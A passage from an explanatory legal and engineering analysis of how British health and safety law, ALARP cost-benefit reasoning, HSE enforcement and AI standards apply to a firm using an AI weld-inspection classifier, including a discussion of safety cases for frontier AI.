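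The inspector who watches the weld classifier's screen is a procedural control, so a document that mainly advised having a person check the output would do badly under these criteria, even if AI specialists thought highly of it.

EN 18286 is for organisations that provide AI systems. The pipe firm only uses one, so the standard does not cover it directly, but the firm can ask the software company whether it follows EN 18286. The British cyber security code covers the pipe firm as a system operator, but does not cover academics who build AI systems purely for research.

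The risks a document covers are harder to judge from its title. Most of the cyber security code concerns attacks, such as someone tampering with training data, and has no bearing on whether the classifier can detect a hairline crack. Yet one provision requires system operators to repeat the evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Another calls for technical measures to make human oversight work where it is a risk control. Both would help with cracked welds, even though the government wrote them for a different purpose. The firm therefore has to go through such a document provision by provision.

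Good practice that emerged after an accident is weak evidence of what a firm should have done before it. HSE expects new plant to meet current good practice as a starting point. When a code becomes stricter, the owner of existing plant should check whether the plant can meet the new standard and upgrade it if that is reasonably practicable.

HSE wrote this policy in 2003 with physical plant in mind, and it is not obvious whether a retrained model counts as new plant or old. The answer may not matter much, because retesting a classifier may take a few days, whereas replacing a pressure vessel can stop production for weeks. The firm would therefore find it harder to argue that the upgrade was not reasonably practicable.

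Under EU law, a provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new duties apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change. A significant design change makes all the duties apply, so the exemption could be short for software that its developer updates every month.

### NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

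NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is one of two documents that come up in almost every discussion of AI standards. It is free, voluntary and meant for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and accountability, and "map" covers the setting in which the system will work and the people it could harm. "Measure" covers testing the system and tracking its risks, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to treat and how to respond when something goes wrong.

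Together, the functions contain 72 short statements of outcomes. One of them, under "measure", comes close to what the pipe firm needs. To meet it, an organisation has to demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, and that the system can fail safely. But NIST lets each organisation set its own tolerance, so the pipe firm could accept one missed crack in fifty and still follow the framework. HSE would ask instead whether the firm could reasonably have reduced that rate further.

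ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, and outside auditors can certify that a firm meets them. The firm has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the firm must justify leaving any out. One control requires the firm to define and document its methods and criteria for testing AI systems, but it sets no minimum detection rate or number of test photographs.

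This is why a certificate proves little about a model. Suppose two pipe firms both have a certificate. The first tested its weld classifier on 5,000 photographs from its own workshop, 300 of them showing cracked welds. The second used 200 clean pictures from the supplier's brochure. Each has written criteria, a signed test report and the minutes of a review meeting. An auditor who checks whether each firm followed its procedures could pass both. A certificate's scope might also cover the chatbot at head office but not the weld classifier.

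Management standards are still useful, because an audit against one ought to find gaps like those in Uber's safety management before the Tempe crash. But the audit cannot show that the software recognises a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

The table applies the relevance test to the pipe firm, assuming that it works in Britain and only uses the classifier.

| Document | Covers the pipe firm? | Covers missed cracks? | Status at the end of 2026 |
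|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Yes | In general terms | Published; no special force in Britain |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Only through the firm's own procedures | Published; binding if a contract requires it |
| EN 18286 | No, it is for providers | Only through the provider's procedures | Published; presumption of conformity in the EU |
| British cyber security code | Yes | Only in a few provisions | Published; voluntary |
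| prEN 18281, on the accuracy of computer vision | Possibly, as a test method | Yes, the closest match | Draft in July 2026 |

In American courts, both documents may count as evidence of reasonable care. Fryc goes further and claims that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care, but the decisions behind this claim support it only weakly. One, from 2000, concerned a school district, and another, from 2012, a cruise line. They support the general principle that industry standards are admissible but are not evidence of how courts treat AI frameworks. Hurwitz and Lu found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive in such cases and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself.

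### How little engineers have agreed on

The closest match in the table is a draft, as is much else the firm would want. In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed international documents on testing AI, measuring classifier performance, human oversight and AI in safety functions as still under development. Its list of major European publications had only two full standards, EN 18286 and one on the competences of professional AI ethicists.

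In 2021 Becker and colleagues found that IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic and software systems that perform safety functions, took no account of systems that learn. At its lowest safety level, the standard made no recommendation for or against using AI to correct faults. Five years later, the international committee is still working on a series of documents about functional safety and AI.

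Hurwitz and Lu place AI in a "pre-standard" phase, in which frameworks and management systems multiply faster than engineering practice settles. This is understandable, because a committee can agree that a firm should hold reviews and keep records without first agreeing how many photographs of cracked welds make an adequate test. The EU has tried to speed up the process, but the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith pointed out that it requested standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". Committees base standards on what engineers have learned from practice, which was limited in some of these areas.

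This shortage of recognised good practice is a problem for regulators as well as firms. An inspector can hardly insist that a firm follow recognised good practice for testing a weld classifier if none exists. But the general duty still applies, so the firm has to make its own case that it has met this duty, using older standards for weld inspection, the useful parts of newer documents and its own test results.

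### Fair notice, paywalls and private rule-makers

Critics have reason to object when voluntary documents lead to penalties, because people should be able to find out what the law requires before anyone punishes them for breaking it. A pipe firm that chose ISO/IEC 42001 in good faith might learn after an accident that the opposing expert prefers a different document.

The usual reply is that the offence lies in breaching the general duty, not in ignoring a standard, and that the firm knows its own machines better than Parliament does. This is fairly convincing for an unguarded blade but weaker for AI, where a careful firm can try in good faith to find out what an inspector will expect and still fail. But a prosecutor or claimant will also struggle to show that the firm should have picked one document out of a dozen.

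The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a sharper version of the problem in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022). An EU directive required manufacturers to measure cigarette emissions by ISO methods, which the EU had not published in its Official Journal. Dutch anti-smoking groups argued that the methods understated what smokers inhale, because smokers' fingers and lips cover tiny filter holes that stay open in the test. The court held that standards which a law makes compulsory bind the public at large only if the EU publishes them. They can still bind companies that can get them through national standards bodies. A pipe firm would have the same access, so the ruling would not help it much.

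Many standards also cost money. Luxembourg's data sheet on standards for the AI Act directs readers to an online shop. One standard is a minor expense for a manufacturer, but an injured worker who wants to check what the employer should have done may need to buy several, because standards refer to one another. NIST's framework is free.

Standards bodies answer that sales pay for their work. But in 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, which had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety. The court reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, even though nobody has to follow them. It also found that the public interest in access outweighed the Commission's reasons for refusing. It did not abolish copyright in standards. The reasoning should extend to EN 18286, now that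 the Commission has given it legal effect, but probably not to ISO/IEC 42001, which is not a harmonised standard under the Act. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org could post standards online for non-commercial use once a law had incorporated them.

A deeper objection is that industry writes its own rules. Large companies can afford to send staff to years of committee meetings, and small firms, unions and patients' groups mostly cannot. This imbalance matters more for standards on AI than for standards on bolts, because a standard on bias or human oversight involves judgements about what people should have to put up with.

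There are some checks on this. The Commission reviews each standard before giving it legal effect, and Smith describes the European committee as one of the largest and most diverse in memory. Courts can also interpret the standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had bought crushed stone that contained pyrite, and the floors of a youth centre in Dublin cracked. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone, although a private body had written it, and that the presumption attached to the standard did not decide whether the stone was good enough under the contract of sale. Suppliers of AI systems should likewise expect that a presumption that satisfies the market regulator may not defeat a customer's claim.

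CEN and CENELEC have weakened one of the checks on AI standards to finish them faster. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a standard that gets a positive result in the public comment stage can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary, but a standard could now give firms a presumption of conformity before known objections to it are resolved.

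The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive the development of EU standards for AI was. On 27 November 2026, she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but she cannot force it to do so.

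## Following good practice or justifying another method

When a document does cover a firm's case, the firm can follow it, or use another method and show that the risk is no greater. Following the document is usually cheaper, because HSE weighed the risks, costs and feasibility when it recognised the practice, and the firm need not repeat that work. An inspector will mostly discuss whether the practice fits the machine and whether staff apply it properly. A firm that prefers its own method needs evidence about its own risks, and for the weld classifier, much of that evidence won't exist until the firm collects it.

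### What HSE accepts

HSE does not normally accept less protection than current good practice would provide. If a firm wants to control a risk differently, HSE seeks assurance that the risk is no greater than it would be under good practice. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for new staff, requires the other method to be "at least as effective". HSE also ruled out accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option" in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular on hazardous installations that it has since withdrawn.

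The pipe firm has to compare its model with a qualified person who examines every photograph. It therefore needs to know how many cracks its inspectors miss, which it may never have measured. It could photograph a few hundred welds, cut them open to find the cracks, and give the same photographs to the inspectors and the model. If the inspectors missed 4% of the cracks and the model missed 3%, the firm would have some evidence for using the model, unless the cracks the model missed were the longest ones.

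Above that minimum, HSE lets a firm drop a stricter standard that the firm had set for itself. If the pipe firm has two people examine each weld where accepted practice is one, it can reduce this to one, but it must justify replacing that person with a model.

A firm can sometimes reuse an existing justification. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles for the nuclear industry, encourages regulators to consider an arrangement copied from one accepted elsewhere without demanding new studies, provided that it is genuinely relevant. The principles cover only nuclear sites, but relevance would matter in any sector. For example, a classifier that works on one manufacturer's welds may fail on another's if the steel and lighting are different.

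HSE may expect more than good practice where one accident could harm many people and the circumstances fall partly outside the scope of that practice. It also gives sound engineering more weight than arguments about the probability of failure, so a firm whose pipes carry high-pressure gas past houses could not rest its case on the model's accuracy. HSE sets out five steps for such cases, shown here with examples from the pipe firm:

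1. Review the accident scenarios and the arrangements for preventing, controlling and limiting an accident. (The model passes a cracked weld and the pipe ruptures beside a house.)
2. Identify the relevant good practice. (Established standards for inspecting welds.)
3. Comply with it as far as it applies.
4. Ask whether any other measures would reduce the risk further. (A pressure test of each finished pipe.)
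5. Work out which of those measures are reasonably practicable and implement them.

People can easily rush the search for other measures, because nobody gets into immediate trouble for failing to think of one. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn circular on major accident hazard sites, reduced the task to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" It added that only a minority of operators would find nothing more to do other than shut the plant.

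Where recognised good practice is missing, as it is for much of AI, HSE wants the firm to follow existing practice as far as it goes and to assess any further measures from first principles. The presumption is that the firm will adopt them. Common sense is often enough to decide, for instance when a measure is cheap and clearly effective. Otherwise the firm may have to calculate and compare the measure's costs and benefits.

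### The ALARP test

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The owner of the mine had to put the risk on one side of the scales and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. The owner had done enough only on showing "a gross disproportion between them". The same judgment, as UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020) quotes it, gives cost less weight as the risk grows. (UKOPA is the association of British onshore pipeline operators.)

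UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, has the test in the form of an inequality. A firm may decline a measure if

cost ÷ benefit > DF

where DF is the disproportion factor. The benefit is the reduction in the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm the accident would do, in money.

Suppose a failed joint would cause £4 million of harm, and the chance of a failure is currently 1 in 200 a year. These figures, and all those in the table, are invented.

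| Measure | Cost a year | Reduction in yearly chance | Benefit a year | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second camera angle | £6,000 | 0.002 | £8,000 | 0.75 |
| Second inspector for welds the model is unsure about | £30,000 | 0.003 | £12,000 | 2.5 |
| Outside laboratory re-examines every weld | £400,000 | 0.004 | £16,000 | 25 |

With a factor of 3, the firm has to add the camera and the second inspector but can decline the laboratory. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which in effect uses a factor of 1, it would have to add only the camera. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) set out to resolve the apparent conflict between the two approaches in *ALARP*.

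Each row assumes the firm adds one measure to its present arrangements. The camera and the second inspector would catch some of the same cracks, so the firm should also work out the figures for using both together.

HSE has no formula for the factor, so choosing it is a matter of judgement. Its rules of thumb date from evidence it gave to the Sizewell B nuclear inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The firm could justify declining the second inspector with a factor of 2 but not with a factor of 3. It should choose the factor before doing the sums, or an inspector may suspect that it worked backwards from the answer.

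HSE also expects firms to vary uncertain inputs, particularly when they want to show that a measure is not worthwhile. If the second inspector prevented only half as many accidents as the table assumes, the ratio would be 5. HSE discounts future costs at 3.5% a year but safety benefits at an effective 1.5%, so £1,000 of safety benefit in ten years counts as about £860 today instead of about £710 at the higher rate. The firm's finances should not affect the result, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ignores whether a duty holder can afford a measure.

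HSE does not accept cost-benefit analysis, however careful, as the only argument for an ALARP decision, and does not let firms use it to undermine existing good practice.

### Whether the disproportion must be gross

According to SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a prosecution, and predates the 1974 Act. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), a judgment in the UK's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording".

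The government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce took up the criticism in November 2025. It recommended regulations requiring safety measures to be proportionate to the risk and allowing a firm to decline a measure without showing gross disproportion. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025), the lawyer Lloyd Nail expects consequences well beyond the nuclear industry. Nail's firm is not neutral, because it had proposed to the taskforce a test that was the same in substance.

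The government backed all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations on 13 March 2026. According to Reed Smith's *UK Government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, it accepted them "in principle" and promised to implement them by the end of 2027. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) is sceptical of the government's case because it regards caution as a founding principle of nuclear safety law, not just an inefficiency. HSE (2025) is separately reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, most of which date from 2001 to 2003.

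A firm deciding now would be wise to apply the gross disproportion test, which ONR's guidance treats as the usual one. A proportionality test might let the firm decline a measure that costs two and a half times its benefit, but a firm that declined it now would be relying on a change in the law.

### The weld radiograph study

In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) worked through almost the same problem as the pipe firm's. They trained an image classifier on X-ray images of welds and asked when a firm should use it in place of an inspector. Three of the five authors list HSE among their affiliations, but the paper is research and not HSE policy.

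They measure the risk of a model by the average cost of acting on its answers. For a weld whose true state is s, the formula is

R(s) = Σ P(o | s) × C(o, s)

where o is an answer the model might give, P(o | s) is the probability of that answer for such a weld, and C(o, s) is the cost of acting on it. The sum runs over all the possible answers. To get the risk for a whole project, the firm averages R(s) over the states of its welds, so it needs an estimate of how many are defective.

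Most of the cost comes from missed defects. The estimate assumes that about three failures in four are minor, such as a leak, and cost around £50,000. The rest are major, such as a rupture, and cost £240,000 on average, so the average failure costs £97,500. The estimate assigns that full amount to a missed lack of penetration (where the weld metal does not reach through the joint), half of it to a missed crack, and a tenth of it to missed porosity (gas bubbles in the metal). A manual examination costs £350 per radiograph.

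They compare three ways of working:

- Manual: an inspector examines every radiograph and, by assumption, never makes a mistake.
- Automated: the firm repairs whatever the model flags and releases the rest.
- Hybrid: the model examines every radiograph, and the inspector sees only those it labels as cracking or lack of penetration.

The table gives the repair costs and the average cost per radiograph for each option.

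| True state of the weld | Repair | Average loss if missed | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | None | None | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,000 | £48,750 | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £500 | £9,750 | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,000 | £97,500 | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The probabilities come from a test on 246 radiographs, of which the model labelled 231 correctly. It labelled two of the 64 cracked welds and seven of the 45 porous ones as sound, and five of the 77 sound welds as defective. It identified all 60 cases of lack of penetration.

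The model got 60 out of 60 radiographs showing lack of penetration right, but Di Francesco and colleagues still estimate a 1 in 64 chance of a miss. Their statistical method starts by assuming that every answer is possible, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary radiograph for each answer. This is sensible, because a model that misses nearly one in twenty would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. At £97,500 a miss, a 1 in 64 chance adds about £1,500 to the average cost of each weld with this defect, which is why the automated option looks expensive even for the defect it identified correctly every time.

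The hybrid saves £306 on each sound weld but costs £2,091 more on each cracked one. If cracks are the only defects, it is the cheapest option when more than 87.2% of the welds are sound. The threshold is 82.4% if the only defect is porosity, and about 84.5% if the three defects are equally common.

### Lowest expected cost and gross disproportion

Choosing the option with the lowest expected cost amounts to using a disproportion factor of 1. Suppose that 900 welds in 1,000 are sound and the defects are equally mixed. Having the inspector check every weld would then cost about £276,000 more than the hybrid on the sound welds and save about £167,000 on the defective ones, nearly all of it by preventing failures. The hybrid is cheaper overall, but the extra cost of manual inspection is only about 1.65 times what it saves, which would be hard to call grossly disproportionate.

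The next table uses the study's own costs with larger factors.

| Disproportion factor | Share of sound welds above which the firm could drop full manual inspection |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest expected cost) | 84.5% |
| 2 | 91.6% |
| 3 | 94.2% |
| 10 | 98.2% |

Di Francesco and colleagues describe ALARP as reducing risk until further reduction becomes "disproportionate", without the word "gross". Their method would therefore fit the taskforce's proposed test better than *Edwards*. They also calculate that, for 100 radiographs showing lack of penetration, more testing of the model is worth at most £5,107, and that a firm quoted a higher price need not pay. Under *Edwards*, however, a quote of £6,000 would not by itself excuse the firm.

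The costs are also purely financial. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, far more than the average cost of a rupture in the study, so a firm whose welds could kill someone would have to enter higher costs. The threshold for cracks also depends on the price of an inspection, and would rise from 87% to about 97% if an inspection cost £100 instead of £350. These are objections to the inputs, and Di Francesco and colleagues stress that a firm can substitute its own.

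The assumption of a perfect inspector is a bigger problem. The authors admit that it is unrealistic but defend it as the hardest benchmark for the model. That is true for the automated option, but the assumption makes the hybrid look better than it is, because the hybrid sends the radiographs it flags to the same perfect inspector.

Suppose instead that the inspector misses one crack in ten. Manual inspection then finds 90% of cracks. On the study's estimates, the automated option finds about 96%, because the firm repairs everything the model flags. The hybrid finds only about 86%, the fewest of the three, since nearly every crack has to get past the model and then past an inspector who can dismiss the warning. (This assumes that the inspector is no better on flagged radiographs than on others. Someone with fewer images to examine might be more alert, or might come to expect false alarms.)

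Adding a human check can make a system less safe if the person can only overrule warnings. The pipe firm could require a second test, such as ultrasound, before anyone dismisses a suspected crack. It could also have the inspector examine a sample of the welds that the model passed, because the dangerous mistakes are among those welds.

Under HSE's policy, if manual inspection is recognised good practice for these welds, the firm has to show that its alternative leaves the risk no greater. Neither the automated option nor the hybrid can meet that condition in the study, which assumes that the inspector misses no cracks and the model misses some. The automated option could meet it if the study used a realistic error rate for inspectors. To justify the classifier, firms therefore seem to need evidence of how often their own inspectors are wrong.

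### Recording the decision

A firm that departs from good practice needs to be able to show later why it thought its method was safe. In some industries, such as offshore oil and gas, the law requires a full safety case. The pipe firm could use a shorter document with the same structure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes that structure as claims, arguments and evidence. The firm might claim that the classifier misses no more cracks than its inspectors did, and offer a comparison on its own welds as evidence. The argument has to connect the evidence to the claim, for instance by explaining why the welds in the comparison resemble the ones the firm will make next year.

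Writers often leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. If they support the claim "the system is safe" with only a test report, a reader cannot tell whether the test was relevant to the risk, even though the document looks complete.

The table lists what a record should contain, with invented entries for the pipe firm. It draws on the steps that Di Francesco and colleagues recommend to safety auditors.

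| Content | Entry for the pipe firm |
|---|---|
| How the model's answers lead to decisions | The firm releases welds that the model scores above 0.95 as sound; an inspector examines the rest |
| Options considered | Manual, automated and hybrid inspection; pressure test of finished pipes |
| Options rejected, with reasons | Outside laboratory for every weld: costs 25 times the benefit |
| Evidence | Results on 2,000 of the firm's own welds, with the margin of error |
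| Who accepted the remaining risk | The production director |
| What reopens the decision | New model version, steel, camera or standard; more than 5% of welds defective |

Those responsible should record the options they rejected as carefully as the one they chose. After an accident, people will ask about the measure that would have prevented it, and a dated entry showing that it was considered and would have cost 25 times its benefit is a much better answer than having no record. The entry should include the numbers, because "not reasonably practicable" states a conclusion without the evidence for it.

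The person who signs should have the power to spend money on reducing the risk further. If a junior engineer signs, the firm has recorded who will get the blame without showing that anyone in charge accepted the risk.

Review triggers work best when someone can check whether they have been met. The 5% limit on defective welds is easy to monitor, while "review if circumstances change" is almost useless. The firm could derive such a limit from its own calculation. With the study's figures and a factor of 3, the case for the hybrid fails once about 6% of welds are defective.

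New versions of the model are harder to watch for. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. A firm that relies on such a model needs a contract that obliges the supplier to announce updates, or at least a fixed set of test welds that it runs through the system every week. The firm should also reconsider its decision when a new standard appears, even if the classifier hasn't changed. For example, once the European standard on the accuracy of computer vision is published, the firm's own test may no longer match good practice.

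### How safety cases fail

Firms often write the case too late. In the foreword to the 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019), the chair of this industry group says hazardous industries typically treat ALARP as a "tick-box" exercise at the end of a project. By then it is too late to make the cheap improvements. Moving a camera costs almost nothing on a drawing but may stop production for days once the line is running. Delay raises the cost side of the inequality, so a firm that waits long enough can make almost any measure look disproportionate.

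People who write a safety case late are also tempted to defend a decision already made. A British military aircraft, the Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway, because Nimrods had flown for decades. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, still has an appendix on the shortcomings and traps in that safety case.

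A different failure occurs when a firm copies a template's content as well as its structure. Templates are useful for structure, and Lee and colleagues offer a set for AI systems so that each developer doesn't have to invent its own. But a supplier's template might include the sentence "a trained operator monitors all outputs", which would be false in a factory where one inspector watches four screens. A reader may not notice the error, since copied text tends to be fluent and complete.

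Other cases are accurate when the firm signs them but are never revisited, and safety engineers call these "shelf-ware". This is a worse problem for AI than for a pressure vessel, because a supplier can replace the model overnight while the machine looks the same.

Regulators can contribute to the problem by asking for too much paperwork. In June 2026 ONR replaced two guides on safety cases with one shorter guide. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the aim is to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical documents that duty holders use in operation, rather than write mainly to satisfy the regulator. ONR is also revising the principles behind its assessments, and the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* links that revision to the taskforce's criticisms. A shorter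 case is easier to keep up to date, but a firm can write a short document for show as easily as a long one, so whether the shift supervisor has opened the case is a better test than its length.

### The debate over frontier AI

Since 2024, researchers have tried to write safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that these cases omit much of the original method. They say most of the cases focus on the moment of release, and the evidence of safety is that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. Aircraft engineers also run tests, including bird-strike tests, but they consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, rather than because it did not crash in testing. Feakins and colleagues want a developer's safety case to begin before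 training and to cover choices such as what to remove from the training data.

Feakins and colleagues also reply to two critics of safety cases. Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Bowen and colleagues interpreted a 1997 British military standard as allowing testing to stop once there was a single compelling case. Feakins and colleagues call this close to a straw man, since the military keeps reviewing its equipment until retiring it.

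The reply to Bowen is convincing, but the reply to Greenblatt is incomplete. It describes a good safety case, whereas he is worried about the ones developers will actually write. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case is used only to rubber-stamp a decision. The Nimrod safety case had a similar problem, even though its industry had far more experience with the method and far less uncertainty about how its product worked.

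Lee and colleagues are more doubtful that the traditional method can work for AI. An aircraft maker starts from a specification and can list most of the ways a part might fail, whereas the developers of a large model discover many of its abilities only after training and often have no agreed right answer to test against. They may have to argue that a new model is no worse than an existing system that nobody certified.

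The disagreement depends partly on how well developers can predict the effect of their early choices. If removing certain documents from the training data reliably prevents a model from helping to make weapons, a safety case that starts before training can record solid evidence. If the effect is uncertain, most of the evidence has to come from testing after training, whatever the document is called. Feakins and colleagues concede part of this. They expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to work poorly for frontier models, and note that the field lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

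Their use of ALARP is less persuasive. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and they suggest that ALARP eases the problem because a developer may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, any measure that reduces its probability has an infinite benefit, so no finite cost could be disproportionate. HSE's withdrawn guidance on major accident sites dealt with extreme risks differently: above a certain level, cost-benefit analysis did not apply, and the operator had to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. A frontier developer would likewise have to show that the risk was tolerable before it could rely on ALARP to stop reducing it.

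## Inspection, prosecution and sentencing under safety law

A firm that departs from good practice must eventually justify its reasons to someone outside the firm, usually an HSE inspector in the case of a British factory. Suppose the pipe firm now lets its classifier release welds that no person has looked at. A customer finds a cracked joint before it leaks and complains to HSE. The inspector who visits can give advice, send a letter, serve a notice or recommend a prosecution. HSE itself prosecutes in England and Wales, but in Scotland it reports the case to the public prosecutor.

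### Measuring the risk gap

Inspectors choose between these responses with the help of HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* (2013). The inspector first judges the actual risk, meaning how badly the work could credibly injure someone and how likely that is. The benchmark risk is what would remain if the firm did everything the relevant standards require. The difference between them is the risk gap:

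risk gap = actual risk − benchmark risk

The inspector rates the possible injury as serious, significant or minor, and its likelihood as probable, possible, remote or nil. A grid, rather than an actual subtraction, then gives the gap as extreme, substantial, moderate or nominal. A second grid covers accidents that could injure many people.

HSE gives the example of a lathe with an unguarded rotating bar. A worker will probably touch the bar at some point and could die, so the actual risk is a probable serious injury. The law requires effective measures to keep people away from the bar. With those in place nobody could touch it, so the benchmark risk is nil and the gap is extreme.

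Only the potential for harm counts at this stage, so it does not help the pipe firm that the cracked joint injured nobody. A pipe that bursts under pressure can kill, so the possible injury is serious whichever inspection method the firm uses. The gap therefore depends on how much more likely a burst is with the classifier than with the inspection the benchmark requires.

If the classifier finds cracks at least as well as a qualified inspector, there is no gap. HSE's *Enforcement decision*, a set of answers for its staff, says that enforcement should not then be necessary, even if some risk remains. A firm could be in this position even if it had ignored every published document on AI. However, inspectors do not normally use detailed calculations, so a small difference in error rates may not change the result in the grid. For example, a model that misses 3% of cracks and an inspector who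 misses 4% could both leave a "remote" chance of injury.

### The authority of the benchmark

The inspector next considers the standard that the firm failed to meet. HSE calls a standard "defined" if an Act, a regulation or an Approved Code specifies it. A standard is "established" if it is published or commonly known. Examples are European standards linked to legislation, and industry guidance that specialists accept as a measure of what the law requires. A standard is "interpretative" if HSE's specialists have not made it generally available, or if the inspector has to work it out from first principles.

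The table shows the response that the model suggests for each combination, before the inspector considers the firm's record.

| Risk gap | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice |
| Substantial | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
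| Moderate | Improvement notice | Letter | Letter |
| Nominal | Verbal warning | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |

HSE can therefore treat two firms that create the same danger differently because only one of them could have looked up what to do. This partly answers the complaint about fair notice, since HSE reserves its harshest response for firms that fell far short of a standard they could have found.

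### HSE's position on AI

HSE said in January 2026 that benchmarks for AI are still developing, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), and repeated this in a later version of the statement with a work plan for 2026/27. HSE tells inspectors to apply first principles where the benchmark is uncertain and to class the result as interpretative. For a substantial gap, the pipe firm could then expect a letter, whereas the owner of an unguarded machine would get a notice. Even an extreme gap would not by itself point to prosecution of the pipe firm.

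A firm would be unwise to rely on this leniency. The inspector is supposed to pick whichever standard best describes what the firm needs to do, and engineers had standards for inspecting welds long before classifiers existed. If the pipe firm replaced a recognised control with a model, the inspector can use the old standard as the benchmark and treat it as established. A model's novelty would help a firm more if the model did a job nobody had done before, such as predicting from camera footage which forklift drivers are tired.

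A missing risk assessment is also easier to penalise than a poor AI model. The duty to assess risks comes from regulations, so its authority is "defined" under HSE's enforcement model, which suggests an improvement notice for a firm that has done no assessment. The inspector does not have to decide how many photographs make an adequate test. But HSE does not usually prosecute over missing paperwork alone.

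Inspectors can move the response up or down, normally by one level, based on the firm's previous incidents and enforcement, the harm done and whether the firm was avoiding minimum legal requirements to save money. The last factor could count against a firm that installed a classifier mainly to cut its inspection staff. Where a breach causes a death, HSE's policy is normally to prosecute, and inspectors must check their decision against that policy even if the table indicates a milder response.

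The position will change as HSE publishes more. HSE plans new guidance in 2026/27 on how safety law applies to AI, has reviewed the main machinery safety standards with AI in mind, and is helping to write international ones. Once it publishes a method for testing classifiers, an inspector could treat that method as established. A pipe firm with a substantial gap would then face a notice instead of a letter, even though its classifier and the law were the same as before.

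Firms cannot easily check how an inspector reached a decision. HSE's *The Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, a short page for businesses, describes the model as a guide that inspectors need not follow strictly. In serious cases the inspector records the reasoning on a form and a manager signs it, but HSE treats the form as legally privileged and does not disclose it. HSE does, however, forbid its staff to decide first and then fill in the form to fit.

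A firm can appeal against a notice to an employment tribunal, and can use evidence that the inspector never saw. In 2013 inspectors prohibited the use of corroded stairways on a Chevron oil platform in the North Sea. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it met the British Standard for strength. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the tribunal could take those results into account. The pipe firm could also test its classifier after receiving a notice, but testing it beforehand would cost less.

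### Approved Codes and the burden of proof

Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, breaking an Approved Code does not "of itself" make anyone liable, but it can shift the burden of proof in court. If the prosecution shows that the firm did not follow a provision of the code relevant to a matter it has to prove, the court must take that matter as proved unless the firm satisfies the court that it complied in another way.

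Suppose a code called for monthly tests of automated inspection equipment. The pipe firm tested its classifier only quarterly, but also ran a set of known cracked welds through it every week. The prosecution would prove that the firm had missed monthly tests. The firm would then have to persuade the court that its weekly check did the same job, and with good records it might well succeed.

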